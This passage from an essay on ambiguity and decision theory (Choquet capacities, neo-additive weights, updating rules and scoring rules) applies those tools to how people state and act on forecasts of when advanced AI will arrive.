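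Let Aᵢ be the event that the plan yields one of its i best outcomes. The i-th best outcome has the weight v(Aᵢ) − v(Aᵢ₋₁), where v(A₀) = 0. The plan's value is the Choquet integral, which is the sum of each outcome's utility multiplied by its weight.

Suppose a patient plan pays 0 if AI arrives early, 50 if it arrives in the middle period and 100 if it arrives late. These payoffs are utilities, so a fair coin toss between 100 and 0 counts as 50. Late arrival is the best outcome, so its weight is its capacity, 0.3. Adding the middle period raises the capacity from 0.3 to 0.6, so the middle period has a weight of 0.3. Adding early arrival raises the capacity from 0.6 to 1, so early arrival has a weight of 0.4. The plan is worth 0.3 × 100 + 0.3 × 50 + 0.4 × 0 = 45.

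An urgent plan has the reverse payoffs, with 100 for early arrival, 50 for the middle period and 0 for late arrival. Early arrival is now the best outcome, so it has a weight of 0.2. The middle period has a weight of 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3, and late arrival has the remaining 0.5. The plan is worth 20 + 15 + 0 = 35.

| | Early | Middle | Late | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights in the patient plan | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 45 |
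| Weights in the urgent plan | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 35 |

Early arrival gets a weight of 0.4 when it is the worst outcome, 0.3 when it ranks second, and 0.2 when it is the best. Only the payoffs differ between these cases, and the forecaster has learned nothing new. The weight can't be a belief about early arrival, because it changes with what is at stake. Gilboa drew the same conclusion from Ellsberg's urns, where the assessment of an event is "not context-free".

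The values alone show the same thing. The two plans' payoffs add up to 100 in every period, so their values would also add up to 100 under any single probability distribution, but here they add up to 80.

### When plans hedge each other

If the forecaster puts half the budget into each plan, the result is 50 whenever AI arrives, so the split is worth 50, which is 10 more than the average value of the two plans. The extra value comes from hedging, since each plan does well when the other does badly. A hedge can also be partial. *Characterizing Optimism and Pessimism Directly through Comonotonicity* (Wakker, 1990) gives an example in which one option has utilities of 17 and 13 in two states of the world and another has 1 and 7. An equal mixture has 9 and 10, so the gap between the states is 1, compared with 4 and 6 for the original options.

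Expected utility rules out a taste for hedging. Its independence axiom requires that if two options are equally good, they stay equally good when we mix each with the same third option in the same proportions. The forecaster finds the patient plan exactly as good as a certain 45. Mixing the patient plan half and half with the urgent plan gives a certain 50. Mixing the certain 45 with the urgent plan in the same way gives 72.5 early, 47.5 in the middle and 22.5 late, which has a Choquet value of only 40. The forecaster therefore prefers the first mixture, which violates the axiom.

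Schmeidler's solution was to require independence only when the options being mixed cannot hedge each other. Two options are comonotonic if they never rank two states in opposite orders. A certain payoff is comonotonic with everything because it pays the same in every state. Suppose the urgent plan in the mixture is replaced with one that pays 100 for late arrival and nothing otherwise. This new plan is comonotonic with the patient plan. Mixing it with either the patient plan or the certain 45 gives a value of 37.5, as independence requires. Schmeidler showed that, under some standard conditions, people satisfy this weaker axiom exactly when their choices fit a Choquet integral.

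The weakened axiom allows Ellsberg's choices. Barnett and Ding, in *Expected Utility Maximization under Weakened Assumptions Consistent with Behavioral Economics*, give a capacity for his three-colour urn, where only the share of red balls is known. Red has a capacity of 1/3, black and yellow have 1/6 each, "black or yellow" has 2/3, and "red or yellow" has 1/2. With a prize of $100, a bet on red is worth $33.33 and a bet on black $16.67, but "black or yellow" is worth $66.67 and "red or yellow" only $50. Adding yellow raises the capacity of black by 1/2 and that of red by only 1/6, because the chance of "black or yellow" is known to be two thirds, while the chance of "red or yellow" is unknown. The original sure-thing principle forbids preferring red to black and then reversing that preference when yellow is added to both bets. Its comonotonic version does not apply here, because a bet on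 red ranks red above black and a bet on black ranks black above red.

Principi, Wakker and Wang (2025) show in *Anticomonotonicity for preference axioms* that, contrary to their own hunch, requiring independence only for options that rank the states in opposite ways is enough to bring back full expected utility, with one probability for each event. Someone who wants to defend expected utility therefore has to defend independence only for such options, and someone who wants to test it should test those. For timelines, that means asking about pairs like the patient and urgent plans, because a forecaster could satisfy independence for any number of plans that all improve with later arrival and still have the capacity above.

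### Convexity and the core

Early arrival adds 0.2 to the capacity when it comes first, 0.3 when it joins either of the other periods and 0.4 when it joins both. A capacity is convex if every event adds at least as much to a larger event as to a smaller one. Formally, for any two events A and B,

v(A or B) + v(A and B) ≥ v(A) + v(B).

The three-date capacity satisfies this. For example, with "early or middle" and "early or late", the left side is 1 + 0.2 and the right side is 0.5 + 0.6. A capacity is concave if the inequality is reversed, and a probability is both convex and concave. In *Choice under Uncertainty with the Best and Worst in Mind*, Chateauneuf, Grant and Eichberger (2003) explain that a convex capacity puts extra weight on low outcomes, which economists read as pessimism, and a concave one puts extra weight on high outcomes, which they read as optimism. They also propose neo-additive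 capacities, which can combine the two. According to Wakker, people who fit the Choquet model never dislike a hedge if their capacity is convex and never welcome one if it is concave.

A convex capacity has a credal set called its core, which contains every probability distribution that gives each event at least its capacity. In the core of the three-date capacity, early arrival has a probability of at least 0.2, and at most 0.4 because "middle or late" must have at least 0.6. The same reasoning gives 0.2 to 0.4 for the middle period and 0.3 to 0.5 for late arrival. As an interval-valued CDF, the core gives a 20–40% chance that AI has arrived by the end of the early period and 50–70% by the end of the middle one.

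When the capacity is convex, a plan's Choquet value equals its maxmin value over the core. To see why, we can build up the patient plan's payoff in steps. It pays 50 if AI arrives in the middle or late, and another 50 if it arrives late, so its expected value under a distribution P is

50 × P(middle or late) + 50 × P(late).

Every distribution in the core gives these events probabilities of at least 0.6 and 0.3, so the expected value is at least 30 + 15 = 45. The Choquet weights, 0.4 for early, 0.3 for middle and 0.3 for late, are themselves a distribution in the core and give exactly 45. For the urgent plan, the worst distribution in the core is 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, which again matches the Choquet weights and gives 35. For each ranking of the periods, the Choquet weights are therefore the distribution in the core that is worst for plans with that ranking.

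### Three forecasters with one capacity

The capacity doesn't establish that the forecaster believes early arrival has a 20–40% chance and judges plans by the worst case, because it also fits people with other combinations of belief and attitude.

| Belief about early, middle and late arrival | Attitude | Value of 100 for early arrival |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly 30%, 30% and 40% | Subtracts 10 points from the probability of every uncertain event | 20 |
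| 20–40%, 20–40% and 30–50% | Maxmin | 20 |
| 10–50%, 10–50% and 20–60% | α-maxmin with α = 0.75 | 20 |

In the second and third rows, the credal set contains every distribution within the intervals. The forecaster in the third row values the bet at 0.75 × 10 + 0.25 × 50 = 20. The three forecasters also agree on the patient plan. Its expected values range from 35 to 75 over the widest set, and 0.75 × 35 + 0.25 × 75 is again 45. All three have the capacity in the first table of this section, so they agree on the value of every plan whose payoff depends only on the period in which AI arrives, and offering them more such plans couldn't tell them apart.

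Yet their beliefs differ, which matters to someone who wants their forecast. The first has a single timeline, while the third can't say whether the chance of early arrival is 10% or 50%.

The capacity of early arrival stays at 0.2 whatever the plan, and only the weights depend on the payoffs. A defender of the model could therefore define belief as the capacity, but then all three forecasters would have the same belief, even though only the first has a single timeline.

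### Credal sets that no capacity can reproduce

Every convex capacity has a core, but many credal sets are not the core of any capacity. A capacity has one number for each event, so it can't represent a belief about how the probabilities of different events are related.

Suppose a forecaster thinks early and middle arrival are equally likely, but can say only that each has a probability between 20% and 35%. A plan pays 100 early, 0 in the middle and 50 late. If that probability is p, the plan's expected value is 100p + 50(1 − 2p), which is 50 for every p, so a maxmin forecaster values the plan at 50.

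A capacity that matches this forecaster's valuations of simple bets must assign 0.2 to early arrival and 0.65 to "early or late", the lowest probability each has in the set. The Choquet weights are then 0.2 for early, 0.45 for late and 0.35 for the middle, and the plan is worth only 42.5. These weights form a distribution that the forecaster had ruled out, with the middle period much more likely than the early one, because the capacity does not record that the two probabilities rise and fall together.

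The credal set from the second section, with a constant yearly chance of 5–20%, has the same problem. Any distribution in that set that gives only an 18.5% chance of arrival within four years must give the fifth year about 4.1%. But if we divide time into the first four years, the fifth year and everything later, and keep only the lowest probability of each event, a distribution that gives 18.5% followed by 8.2% is also allowed. A set that comes from a model of how AI develops will usually link dates in this way, so a capacity will often make the forecaster look more cautious than they are.

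### Machina's examples

The economist Mark Machina criticized the Choquet model much as Ellsberg had criticized Savage's. In *Ambiguity Aversion with Three or More Outcomes* (2014), he argued that choices with three or more outcomes can reveal attitudes to ambiguity that never appear in Ellsberg's two-outcome bets. In an example from 2009, an urn holds 101 balls. Fifty are numbered 1 or 2, and fifty-one are numbered 3 or 4, in unknown proportions within each group.

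| Option | Ball 1 | Ball 2 | Ball 3 | Ball 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $8,000 | $8,000 | $4,000 | $4,000 |
| B | $8,000 | $4,000 | $8,000 | $4,000 |
| C | $12,000 | $8,000 | $4,000 | $0 |
| D | $12,000 | $4,000 | $8,000 | $0 |

Option A has a known 50 in 101 chance of winning the larger prize. Option B's chance is unknown, but a best guess is very slightly higher because of the extra ball. Someone who dislikes unknown odds may well choose A. Options C and D both involve unknown odds, so the extra ball may be enough to make the same person choose D.

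The Choquet model rules out that combination. In both pairs, the choice depends only on whether "1 or 2" has a higher capacity than "1 or 3", because the terms for the best and worst outcomes cancel. A person who prefers A to B must therefore prefer C to D. *On the Ellsberg and Machina paradoxes* (Sharpe, 2023) reports that experiments later confirmed Machina's paradox, and that the paradox is also a problem for maxmin, α-maxmin and several other models.

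A few theories can accommodate Machina's examples. Dillenberger and Segal (2015), in *Recursive Ambiguity and Machina's Examples*, showed that an older model of Segal's accommodates all of them. It treats an unknown urn as two lotteries in a row, one that settles the mix and one that draws the ball, and the person does not simply multiply their chances together. Sharpe's own model gives each event two numbers, one for the belief that the evidence supports and one for what the person adds by judgement. In the three-colour urn, black has 0 from the evidence and perhaps 1/3 from judgement, and an ambiguity-averse person gives the second number less weight. This separates belief from attitude neatly when everyone can see what the evidence supports, but timeline forecasters disagree about what it supports.

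The experiments don't all support Machina's intuitions, either. Chen and Schonger (2014) tested an example in which one option has its ambiguity among the low outcomes and the other among the high ones. The Choquet model predicts indifference between the two. In three online and laboratory experiments, people instead preferred ambiguity at the low outcomes, the reverse of what Machina had expected.

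Machina's examples give no reason to distrust a capacity when a question has only two outcomes, as "Will the milestone arrive by 2030?" does. A funder who compares programmes with different payoffs at many dates has more reason to worry.

### Choices over time

A forecaster with a capacity may also make a plan and then abandon it without learning anything unexpected. Suppose a funder with the three-date capacity will receive 100 if AI arrives early. If it doesn't, the funder chooses between 45 for sure and a gamble that pays 100 if AI arrives late and nothing if it arrives in the middle period.

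Suppose the funder has to commit in advance. The gamble gives 100 early, 0 in the middle and 100 late, which is worth 100 × 0.6 = 60. The certain payment gives 100 early and 45 otherwise, which is worth 0.2 × 100 + 0.8 × 45 = 56, so the funder commits to the gamble.

Now the early period passes without AI arriving. If the funder updates every distribution in the core, the lowest probability of late arrival is 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.4), or 42.9%. The gamble is then worth 42.9, less than the certain 45, so the funder wants to switch. The payment for early arrival had hedged the gamble, but it is no longer possible. A funder with a single probability distribution would never reverse, because that payment is the same under both options and would cancel.

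The reversal can cost the funder money. Suppose the funder starts with the certain payment and pays 1 to exchange it for the gamble. If AI does not arrive in the early period, the funder pays another 1 to change back. The funder ends up with 99 if AI arrives early and 43 otherwise, but would have had 100 or 45 by doing nothing.

A funder who looks ahead will foresee the second exchange and refuse the first, much as the maxmin bettor in Elga's example avoided a loss by planning. But the funder then can't carry out the plan that looked best at the start, unless somebody enforces it. The funder could instead change the updating rule so that they stick to the original plan. Their later beliefs would then depend on which plan they had made, which is hard to accept if the aim is to report how likely late arrival is.

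Some economists think such trouble shows that the approach is mistaken. As Sharpe notes, Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein argue that Ellsberg's choices are errors of computation and that the models built on them don't describe rational beliefs. Nehring agrees that these models don't present Ellsberg's choices as rational responses to ambiguity, but rejects the conclusion that only expected utility is rational. Nehring thinks a person without firm probabilities should look for options that do reasonably well under all the probabilities they consider possible. Because those options depend on what else is available, the person may legitimately break the usual rules of consistency.

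That defence works better for a funder choosing between programmes than for someone who repeatedly pays to swap one for another and back. But who is right matters less for reading forecasts, because even if a forecaster's dislike of unknown odds is a mistake, their answers still mix that dislike with their belief.

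## Optimism, pessimism and insensitivity in a stated forecast

Specifying a capacity takes one number for every combination of periods except none and all. That is six numbers for a forecaster who divides the future into three periods, and 1,022 for one who divides it into ten. Economists therefore often use the neo-additive capacity, which needs only an ordinary probability distribution and two more numbers. Chateauneuf and colleagues describe it as the simplest generalization of subjective expected utility that allows for both optimism and pessimism.

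### One belief and two further numbers

The forecaster has a probability P(E) for each event E but doesn't fully trust it. If the event is neither impossible nor certain, its capacity is

v(E) = (1 − δ)P(E) + δ(1 − α).

The parameters δ and α both range from 0 to 1. δ measures how much the person distrusts P, and α measures how pessimistically they respond to ambiguity. When δ = 0, the capacity equals P and α has no effect. When δ = 1, every uncertain event gets 1 − α, regardless of P.

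With δ = 0.2 and α = 0.75, the formula is 0.8 × P(E) + 0.05. A belief of 2% becomes a weight of 6.6%, 30% becomes 29%, and 98% becomes 83.4%. The formula raises small probabilities, lowers large ones, and barely changes those near 25%, because the weight equals the belief when P(E) = 1 − α, whatever δ is. A 10-point rise in belief raises the weight by only 8 points. This insensitivity depends only on δ. Pessimism lowers the weights of all uncertain events by the same amount.

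The symbols mean different things in different papers. *A Simple Axiomatization of Neo-Additive Choquet Expected Utility Theory* (Asano, Kojima and Miyagishima, 2022) uses α for optimism, and *Piecewise Additivity for Nonexpected Utility* (Webb, 2015) uses δ for the weight on the best outcome. A reader who took α = 0.75 to mean optimism rather than pessimism would turn the 30% belief into 39% instead of 29%.

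To value a plan with several outcomes, we apply the Choquet weights from the previous section. The best outcome gets (1 − δ)P + δ(1 − α), each middling outcome gets (1 − δ)P, because the constant is already included, and the worst gets what remains, (1 − δ)P + δα. Adding up gives

value = (1 − δ) × expected utility + δ × [α × worst + (1 − α) × best].

Suppose the forecaster assigns probabilities of 30%, 30% and 40% to early, middle and late arrival. The patient plan pays 0, 50 and 100 in those periods, so its expected utility is 55 and its value is 0.8 × 55 + 0.2 × 25 = 49. The urgent plan pays 100, 50 and 0, so its expected utility is 45 and its value is 41. As Webb points out, plans with the same best and worst outcomes always rank by expected utility, so the forecaster's attitude to ambiguity can't reverse the order of these two.

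Attitude to ambiguity can change which plan is better when the plans' best or worst payoffs differ. The crash plan described earlier pays 10 at best, the slow plan pays 4 at best, and both pay nothing at worst. Under expected utility, the crash plan is better when the chance of arrival within four years is above 28.6%. With δ = 0.2 and α = 0.75, the threshold falls to 25.9%. Although the funder is fairly pessimistic, they favour the crash plan slightly more than under expected utility, because the plans have the same worst payoff and the crash plan has the higher best payoff.

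Chateauneuf and colleagues use the formula to explain why the same person may buy both insurance and lottery tickets. Extra weight on the worst outcome makes insurance attractive, and extra weight on the best outcome makes the lottery attractive. The formula can easily overstate this effect. If our forecaster valued money in proportion to its amount, they would pay up to $151 to insure against a 1-in-1,000 chance of losing $1,000, and up to $51 for a 1-in-1,000 chance of winning $1,000, although the expected loss or gain is $1 in each case.

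These prices arise because the model's weight jumps from 0 for an impossible event to 5% for one that is barely possible. Webb replaces the jumps near 0 and 1 with steep straight lines and keeps the middle unchanged. If the steep parts cover beliefs below 10% and above 90%, a belief of 2% gets a weight of 2.6% instead of 6.6%, and a belief of 98% gets 95.4%. The simple formula is therefore reasonable for a 30% chance that a milestone arrives within four years, but a poor guide to a 0.1% chance that it arrives next week.

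### The same weights from a credal set

Chateauneuf and colleagues show that when there are finitely many states, a person who uses these weights makes the same choices as an α-maxmin decision-maker with a certain credal set. This set contains every distribution that gives each state at least (1 − δ) times its probability under P. With δ = 0.2, each member is a mixture of 80% P and 20% of any distribution.

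For an event with P = 30%, the lowest probability in the set is 0.8 × 30% = 24%, when the other fifth of the weight is placed entirely on the event not happening. The highest is 24% + 20% = 44%, when that fifth is placed entirely on the event happening. Applying α-maxmin to this interval gives 0.75 × 24% + 0.25 × 44% = 29%, the same as before.

Under this scheme, every uncertain event gets an interval exactly 20 points wide, even an event with a probability of 2%, which gets 1.6–21.6%. A set that comes from a model of AI progress will rarely have intervals of equal width. With a constant yearly chance of 5–20%, the interval was 15 points wide after one year and about 40 after four. The neo-additive set suits someone who thinks "my forecast is probably about right, but I could be missing anything", and not someone undecided between two definite theories.

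Even in this simple model, people with quite different beliefs can give the same answers. Our forecaster with a 30% belief has a weight of 29% for arrival by some date and 61% for no arrival by then. Someone with a belief of 18%, δ = 0.5 and α = 0.6 has the same two weights, but their interval is 9–59%, while our forecaster's is 24–44%. Chateauneuf and colleagues prove that when at least three separate events have positive weight, the whole capacity determines P and both attitude numbers. This is an advantage over capacities in general, but it holds only if the person has a capacity of this form.

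### Optimism about what?

α concerns the payoff that a person attaches to an event, so the same attitude can push a forecast in either direction. It does not measure optimism about AI timelines in the ordinary sense, which might mean expecting AI soon or expecting it to turn out well.

Suppose two people both believe that a milestone has a 30% chance of arriving by 2030, and both have δ = 0.2 and α = 0.75. One hopes for early AI. For that person, arrival is the good outcome and gets a weight of 29%. The other dreads it. Arrival is now the bad outcome and gets 0.24 + 0.15, or 39%. With an optimistic α of 0.25 the two swap places:

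| Pessimism | Weight on arrival if the person hopes for it | Weight on arrival if the person dreads it |
|---|---|---|
| α = 0.75 | 29% | 39% |
| α = 0.5 | 34% | 34% |
| α = 0.25 | 39% | 29% |

A figure of 39% could therefore come from a pessimist who dreads early AI or an optimist who looks forward to it. At α = 0.5, hope and dread make no difference, but insensitivity still raises the weight 4 points above the belief.

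The effect on a whole timeline is larger than these figures suggest. Take a forecaster who believes in a constant yearly chance of arrival with a median of ten years, and suppose they report their weights as if they were probabilities:

| What the forecaster reports (δ = 0.2, α = 0.75) | 10% date | Median | 90% date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Their belief | 1.5 years | 10 years | 33 years |
| Their weights, if they hope for arrival | 0.9 years | 11.9 years | Never |
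| Their weights, if they dread arrival | At once | 8.3 years | 40 years |

Hope and dread move the median by more than three years between them. Both also stretch the range of dates at each end, because insensitivity raises the chance of very early arrival and lowers the chance that the milestone has arrived by a late date. A broad distribution of the kind that Toby Ord recommends might thus be partly an expression of distrust in some narrower belief. The forecaster who hopes for arrival never reaches 90%, since their weight on arrival by any date stays below 85%. (The "at once" in the last row is the jump again, and in Webb's version it would be a short delay.)

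All this is inferred from the model rather than observed in AI forecasters. It assumes that people asked for a probability give the weight they would act on, but some may be able to set their hopes aside and report P. It also assumes that they have a payoff in mind. An unpaid survey doesn't specify one, so a respondent might be thinking about their job, their shares in an AI company, human extinction or the embarrassment of a wrong forecast. Two respondents with the same belief and attitude could therefore shift their answers in opposite directions, and averaging would remove the bias only if the upward and downward shifts happened to cancel out.

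The possible shift is not negligible compared with the adjustments forecasters make openly. Halstead, for example, cut the probability of an Automated Coder by 2030 from 70% to 60%. Someone who believed the 70%, hoped for the event and had the attitudes in our example would have given the event a weight of 61%.

### Updating the distrust as well as the belief

When evidence arrives, a forecaster with a neo-additive capacity has P, δ and α to revise. *Comparing Three Ways to Update Choquet Beliefs* (Eichberger, Grant and Kelsey, 2009) examines three rules, which all revise P in the ordinary way but differ in how they treat the attitude.

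Suppose the forecaster with beliefs of 30%, 30% and 40% holds a bet that pays 100 for late arrival, and the early period passes without AI. The belief in late arrival rises from 40% to 57.1%. The bet's value now depends on how we treat early arrival, which is no longer possible. With a capacity, unlike with a single probability distribution, that treatment changes how the remaining outcomes rank, and therefore their weights.

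| Rule | Payoff assumed for the excluded early period | New δ | New α | Value of the bet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic rule | The worst, 0 | 0.08 | 0 | 60.7 |
| Dempster–Shafer rule | The best, 100 | 0.21 | 1 | 45.1 |
| Generalized Bayes rule | What the bet is now worth, 48.7 | 0.26 | 0.75 | 48.7 |

Any news makes the forecaster a complete optimist under the optimistic rule and a complete pessimist under the Dempster–Shafer rule, however mild their attitude was before. Eichberger and colleagues prefer the generalized Bayes rule because it leaves α unchanged. That seems right if α reflects temperament, since a few years passing without AI is a strange reason for someone's temperament to change.

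The generalized Bayes rule does change δ. After the forecaster learns B, the new value is

δ / (δ + (1 − δ)P(B)),

which is higher than before unless B was certain. If B was a surprise, the rise is easy to defend. For someone who started with δ = 0.2, an event with a 4% chance raises distrust to 0.86, and a forecaster whose model has just failed that badly, as the AI Futures group's did in November 2026, ought to trust it less. But distrust also rises, more slowly, when things go as expected. Under this rule, no evidence can ever restore the forecaster's confidence.

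### How more evidence can lead to fifty-fifty

Zimper (2012), in *The emergence of “fifty-fifty” probability judgments through Bayesian updating under ambiguity*, uses this feature to explain why people answer "50%" in surveys far more often than their evidence seems to justify, and why many keep doing so as they get more information. In Zimper's model, people end up at 50% because they have seen a lot of evidence, whereas the usual explanation is that 50% means "don't know".

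In the model, an event may happen in each of a long series of independent trials, always with the same unknown chance. A person watches the trials, updates by the generalized Bayes rule and announces a probability. They receive a penalty based on the distance between that probability and the true chance, and doubling the distance more than doubles the penalty.

Suppose the penalty is the squared distance, α is 0.75, δ starts at 0.01, and the person initially treats every chance from 0 to 1 as equally likely. They see the event happen in three of the first four trials. The exact sequence they saw had a prior probability of 1 in 20, so δ rises to 0.17. An ordinary Bayesian would now announce 67%, but this person announces 58% to limit the damage if the true chance turns out to be near zero. After eight trials with six successes, the ordinary Bayesian would announce 70%. The exact sequence of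 eight had a prior probability of 1 in 252, so δ is now 0.72. Limiting the worst possible error now matters most, so the person announces 50%, the forecast that keeps that error smallest.

More trials don't help, because any long sequence was improbable in advance. δ rises towards 1 and the answer stays at 50%, even if the event keeps happening nine times out of ten. Zimper proves that the answer settles at 50% after finitely many trials for any starting δ above zero, as long as the person is not a complete optimist. Even a starting δ of 0.01 therefore makes a large difference, since someone with δ = 0 almost always learns the true chance.

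The result casts doubt on the updating rule as much as it explains what people do, because it depends on how finely the person records the evidence. If they note only that six of eight trials succeeded, and not the order, the evidence had a probability of 1 in 9. δ then rises to just 0.08, and they announce 66%. The order carries no information about the chance of success, so it is hard to see why remembering it should move anyone from 66% to 50%. A timeline forecaster who follows every benchmark and product launch also has evidence that was very improbable in its details, and it would be odd if following the news closely made their forecast worthless to them.

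There is still a case for the generalized Bayes rule. Suppose that, once the early period has passed, a bet is worth exactly as much as a certain 48.7. It seems natural that, beforehand, the same bet with a payoff of 48.7 added for early arrival should also be worth 48.7, and under the rule it is. Eichberger, Grant and Lefort (2009), in *Neo-additive capacities and updating*, show that this kind of consistency condition, together with two others, singles out a family of capacities only somewhat larger than the neo-additive ones. Someone who wants to avoid the drift to 50% therefore has to give up either a plausible condition or the capacity itself.

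### What people's choices show

Ellsberg suspected early on that the dislike of unknown odds would reverse for unlikely events. Dimmock, Kouwenberg and Wakker tested this in *Ambiguity Attitudes in a Large Representative Sample* (2016) with 666 Dutch people who could win €15. Besides the two-colour urn, they used an urn with balls of ten colours in unknown proportions. By symmetry, a bet on one colour has a 10% chance of winning, and a bet on the other nine has a 90% chance.

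| Chance by symmetry | Average matching probability | Median matching probability |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 22% | 10% |
| 50% | 40% | 39% |
| 90% | 69% | 89% |

A straight line through the averages gives a δ of about 0.41 and an α of about 0.65. On average, then, people preferred the unknown urn when winning was unlikely and avoided it when winning was likely. But the median participant hardly distorted the 10% and 90% chances, and much of the average distortion comes from people with extreme answers.

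Half of the original participants faced the same choices without real prizes. They appeared less averse to ambiguity, mainly because of answers from people with little education, and their measured attitudes rarely helped to explain their financial decisions. This is a reason to doubt that unpaid answers reveal the attitudes people act on, although the choices were imaginary bets rather than forecasts.

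With urns, everybody can agree on the underlying chance. For events outside the laboratory, the evidence comes from a larger study, *The Distribution and Relevance of Ambiguity Attitudes* (2025), in which von Gaudecker, Wogrolly and Zimpelmann asked roughly 2,200 Dutch people to bet on the Amsterdam stock index in six waves between 2018 and 2021. In the two decades to 2019, the index had risen by more than 10% in 24% of half-year periods. The average matching probability was 36% for such a rise and 52% for no such rise.

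Von Gaudecker and colleagues fitted the neo-additive model to each person's answers. The median insensitivity was 0.6, and pessimism was slight, with an α of about 0.55. Someone with those values gives a weight of 31% to an event they think has a 10% chance, and 63% to one they think has a 90% chance. Average insensitivity didn't fall significantly between the early and late waves, so familiarity with the questions didn't remove it. Insensitivity would rise towards 1 if people updated in Zimper's way, and it didn't, although participants were not watching repeated trials of an event with a fixed chance.

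Individuals again differ widely from the averages. Von Gaudecker and colleagues sorted people into four groups, each with 20–30% of the sample. One group treated unknown odds almost like known ones. Two were very insensitive, one of them averse to ambiguity and the other mildly attracted to it. The fourth group answered so erratically that little could be inferred about their attitude. In a typical wave, more than half of participants at least once gave an event a higher matching probability than a broader event that included it, which no capacity allows.

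The people who treated unknown odds like known ones were the most educated and the best with numbers. AI forecasters probably resemble them more than the average participant, so a δ of 0.6 is likely too high for most forecasters. But insensitivity also depends partly on the subject. When participants bet on winter temperatures in one wave, their aversion was almost the same as for the stock market, but their insensitivity was somewhat higher. It may also be higher for AI timelines, because few subjects leave people as unsure of their own probabilities.

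The pattern reverses for losses. *Testing Ambiguity Models through the Measurement of Probabilities for Gains and Losses* (Baillon and Bleichrodt, 2015) reports two experiments with stock indices in which people were averse to ambiguity for likely gains and unlikely losses, and attracted to it for unlikely gains and likely losses. The neo-additive formula can produce all four attitudes. With α = 0.75, a person gives too much weight to gains with a probability below 25% and too little to more likely ones. For losses, the change from too much weight to too little comes at 75%.

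For a timeline, this means that hope and dread shift the weights in opposite directions in the middle of the curve but in the same direction at each end. Someone who believes there is a 2% chance of very early AI gives it a weight of 6.6% if they hope for it and 16.6% if they dread it. A 98% chance that AI arrives eventually becomes 83.4% or 93.4%, respectively. The evidence for such shifts is best for moderately unlikely events. *Zooming in on Ambiguity Attitudes* notes that several studies have confirmed Ellsberg's conjecture for chances of 10–30%, but also that people who had experience of unlikely ambiguous events found them less attractive. Nobody has experience of the arrival of advanced AI, so such experience can't correct a forecaster's small probabilities.

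## What scoring rules reward when the probability is unknown

Under a proper scoring rule, a forecaster who has one probability and cares only about the expected score does best by reporting that probability. For a forecaster with a credal set (a set of probabilities), each report has a range of expected scores, so the best report depends on how they compare those ranges.

### One number from a maxmin forecaster

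Suppose a maxmin forecaster has to state a single probability r and will receive a Brier score, where lower is better. If the event's probability is p, the expected score is

p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r² = p(1 − 2r) + r².

If the report r is below 50%, 1 − 2r is positive, so the expected score gets worse as p rises, and the worst case is the upper end of the interval. If r is above 50%, the worst case is the lower end. At 50%, the term with p vanishes and the score is 0.25 whether or not the event happens.

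A maxmin forecaster reports 50% if the interval contains it, and otherwise reports the end nearest 50%. If the interval for arrival within four years is 18.5–59%, the forecaster reports 50%. The worst case for any lower report is p = 59%, so raising the report improves its worst expected score, while the worst case for any higher report is p = 18.5%, so lowering it does. If the interval is 10–30%, the worst case for every report below 50% is p = 30%, and reporting 30% gives the best expected score in that case. Its worst expected score is 0.21, compared with 0.22 for the midpoint, 20%.

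The attraction of 50% comes from the Brier score. In *Elicitation for sets of probabilities and distributions* (2025), Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues give another strictly proper score, with a penalty of 1 − 3r² + 2r³ if the event happens and 2r³ if it doesn't. Someone with one probability still does best by reporting it. But the report that receives the same penalty whether or not the event happens is 57.7%, so the forecaster with an interval of 18.5–59% reports 57.7% instead of 50%. The forecaster with an interval of 10–30% still reports 30%.

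Milder pessimism gives other answers. If the forecaster uses α-maxmin, the Brier score produces these reports:

| Pessimism (α) | Report for 18.5–59% | Report for 10–30% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (maxmin) | 50% | 30% |
| 0.75 | 49% | 25% |
| 0.5 | 39% | 20% |
| 0.25 | 29% | 15% |
| 0 | 18.5% | 10% |

A forecaster's other interests can also affect the report. Suppose the forecaster loses k if AI doesn't arrive, measured so that k = 1 is the gap between the best and worst possible Brier scores. This loss makes no difference to a forecaster with one probability, because no report can change it. For a maxmin forecaster, it changes which probability is the worst case. The expected total loss is p(1 − 2r − k) + r² + k, so the term with p vanishes at r = (1 − k)/2 instead of at 50%. With k = 0.5, the forecaster with the 18.5–59% interval reports 25%. Once k reaches 1, non-arrival is at least as bad as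 arrival whatever they report, so they report the bottom of the interval, 18.5%. A forecaster who would lose as much from arrival reports the top, 59%.

If the best and worst scores differ by $100, having $100 of AI shares at risk is enough to have this effect. The calculation assumes that the forecaster adds the shares and the prize together. A forecaster who thinks about the contest in isolation will still say 50%.

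A whole timeline depends on one further choice. With a yearly chance of 5–20%, suppose an organiser asks about three dates:

| Years from now | Interval | Report if each date is judged alone | Report if the three scores are added up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 18.5–59.0% | 50% | 28% |
| 10 | 40.1–89.3% | 50% | 52% |
| 20 | 64.2–98.8% | 64% | 73% |

A forecaster who judges each date separately ends up with a curve that gives no chance of arrival between the fourth and tenth years, although every distribution in the set gives some chance. If the forecaster adds up the scores instead, they have to find one distribution that is the worst case for all three dates at once. The best reply is a mixture with about a quarter of the weight on the 20% rate.

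Even adding up the scores doesn't help a forecaster who rules nothing out. Schervish and colleagues show that such a forecaster answers 50% for every date except the last when asked for the chance of arrival by each date. That puts half the probability on the first period and half on the final one. When asked instead for the chance of arrival in each period, the same forecaster spreads the probability equally. A survey could therefore get two different timelines from one person by asking the same question in two equivalent ways.

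### Why no score makes honest intervals pay

If an organiser asked for an interval and scored it by whichever end was more favourable, everyone would report 0–100%. *Forecasting with Imprecise Probabilities* (Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane, 2011) begins with a natural extension of the Brier score that works this way. The penalty is (1 − upper end)² if the event happens and (lower end)² if it doesn't, so a report of 0–100% always gets a perfect score of 0.

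The obvious fix is to penalise width. If the penalty equals the width, an honest report of 25–75% scores 0.0625 + 0.5 = 0.5625 whatever happens, while a report of exactly 50% scores 0.25, so a forecaster with that interval does better by reporting 50%. If the penalty is a quarter of the width, 25–75% scores 0.1875 whatever happens, which is better than 50% (0.25), 40–60% (0.21) or 0–100% (0.25). Every forecaster whose interval is centred on 50% then does best by reporting 25–75%, whatever the interval's true width.

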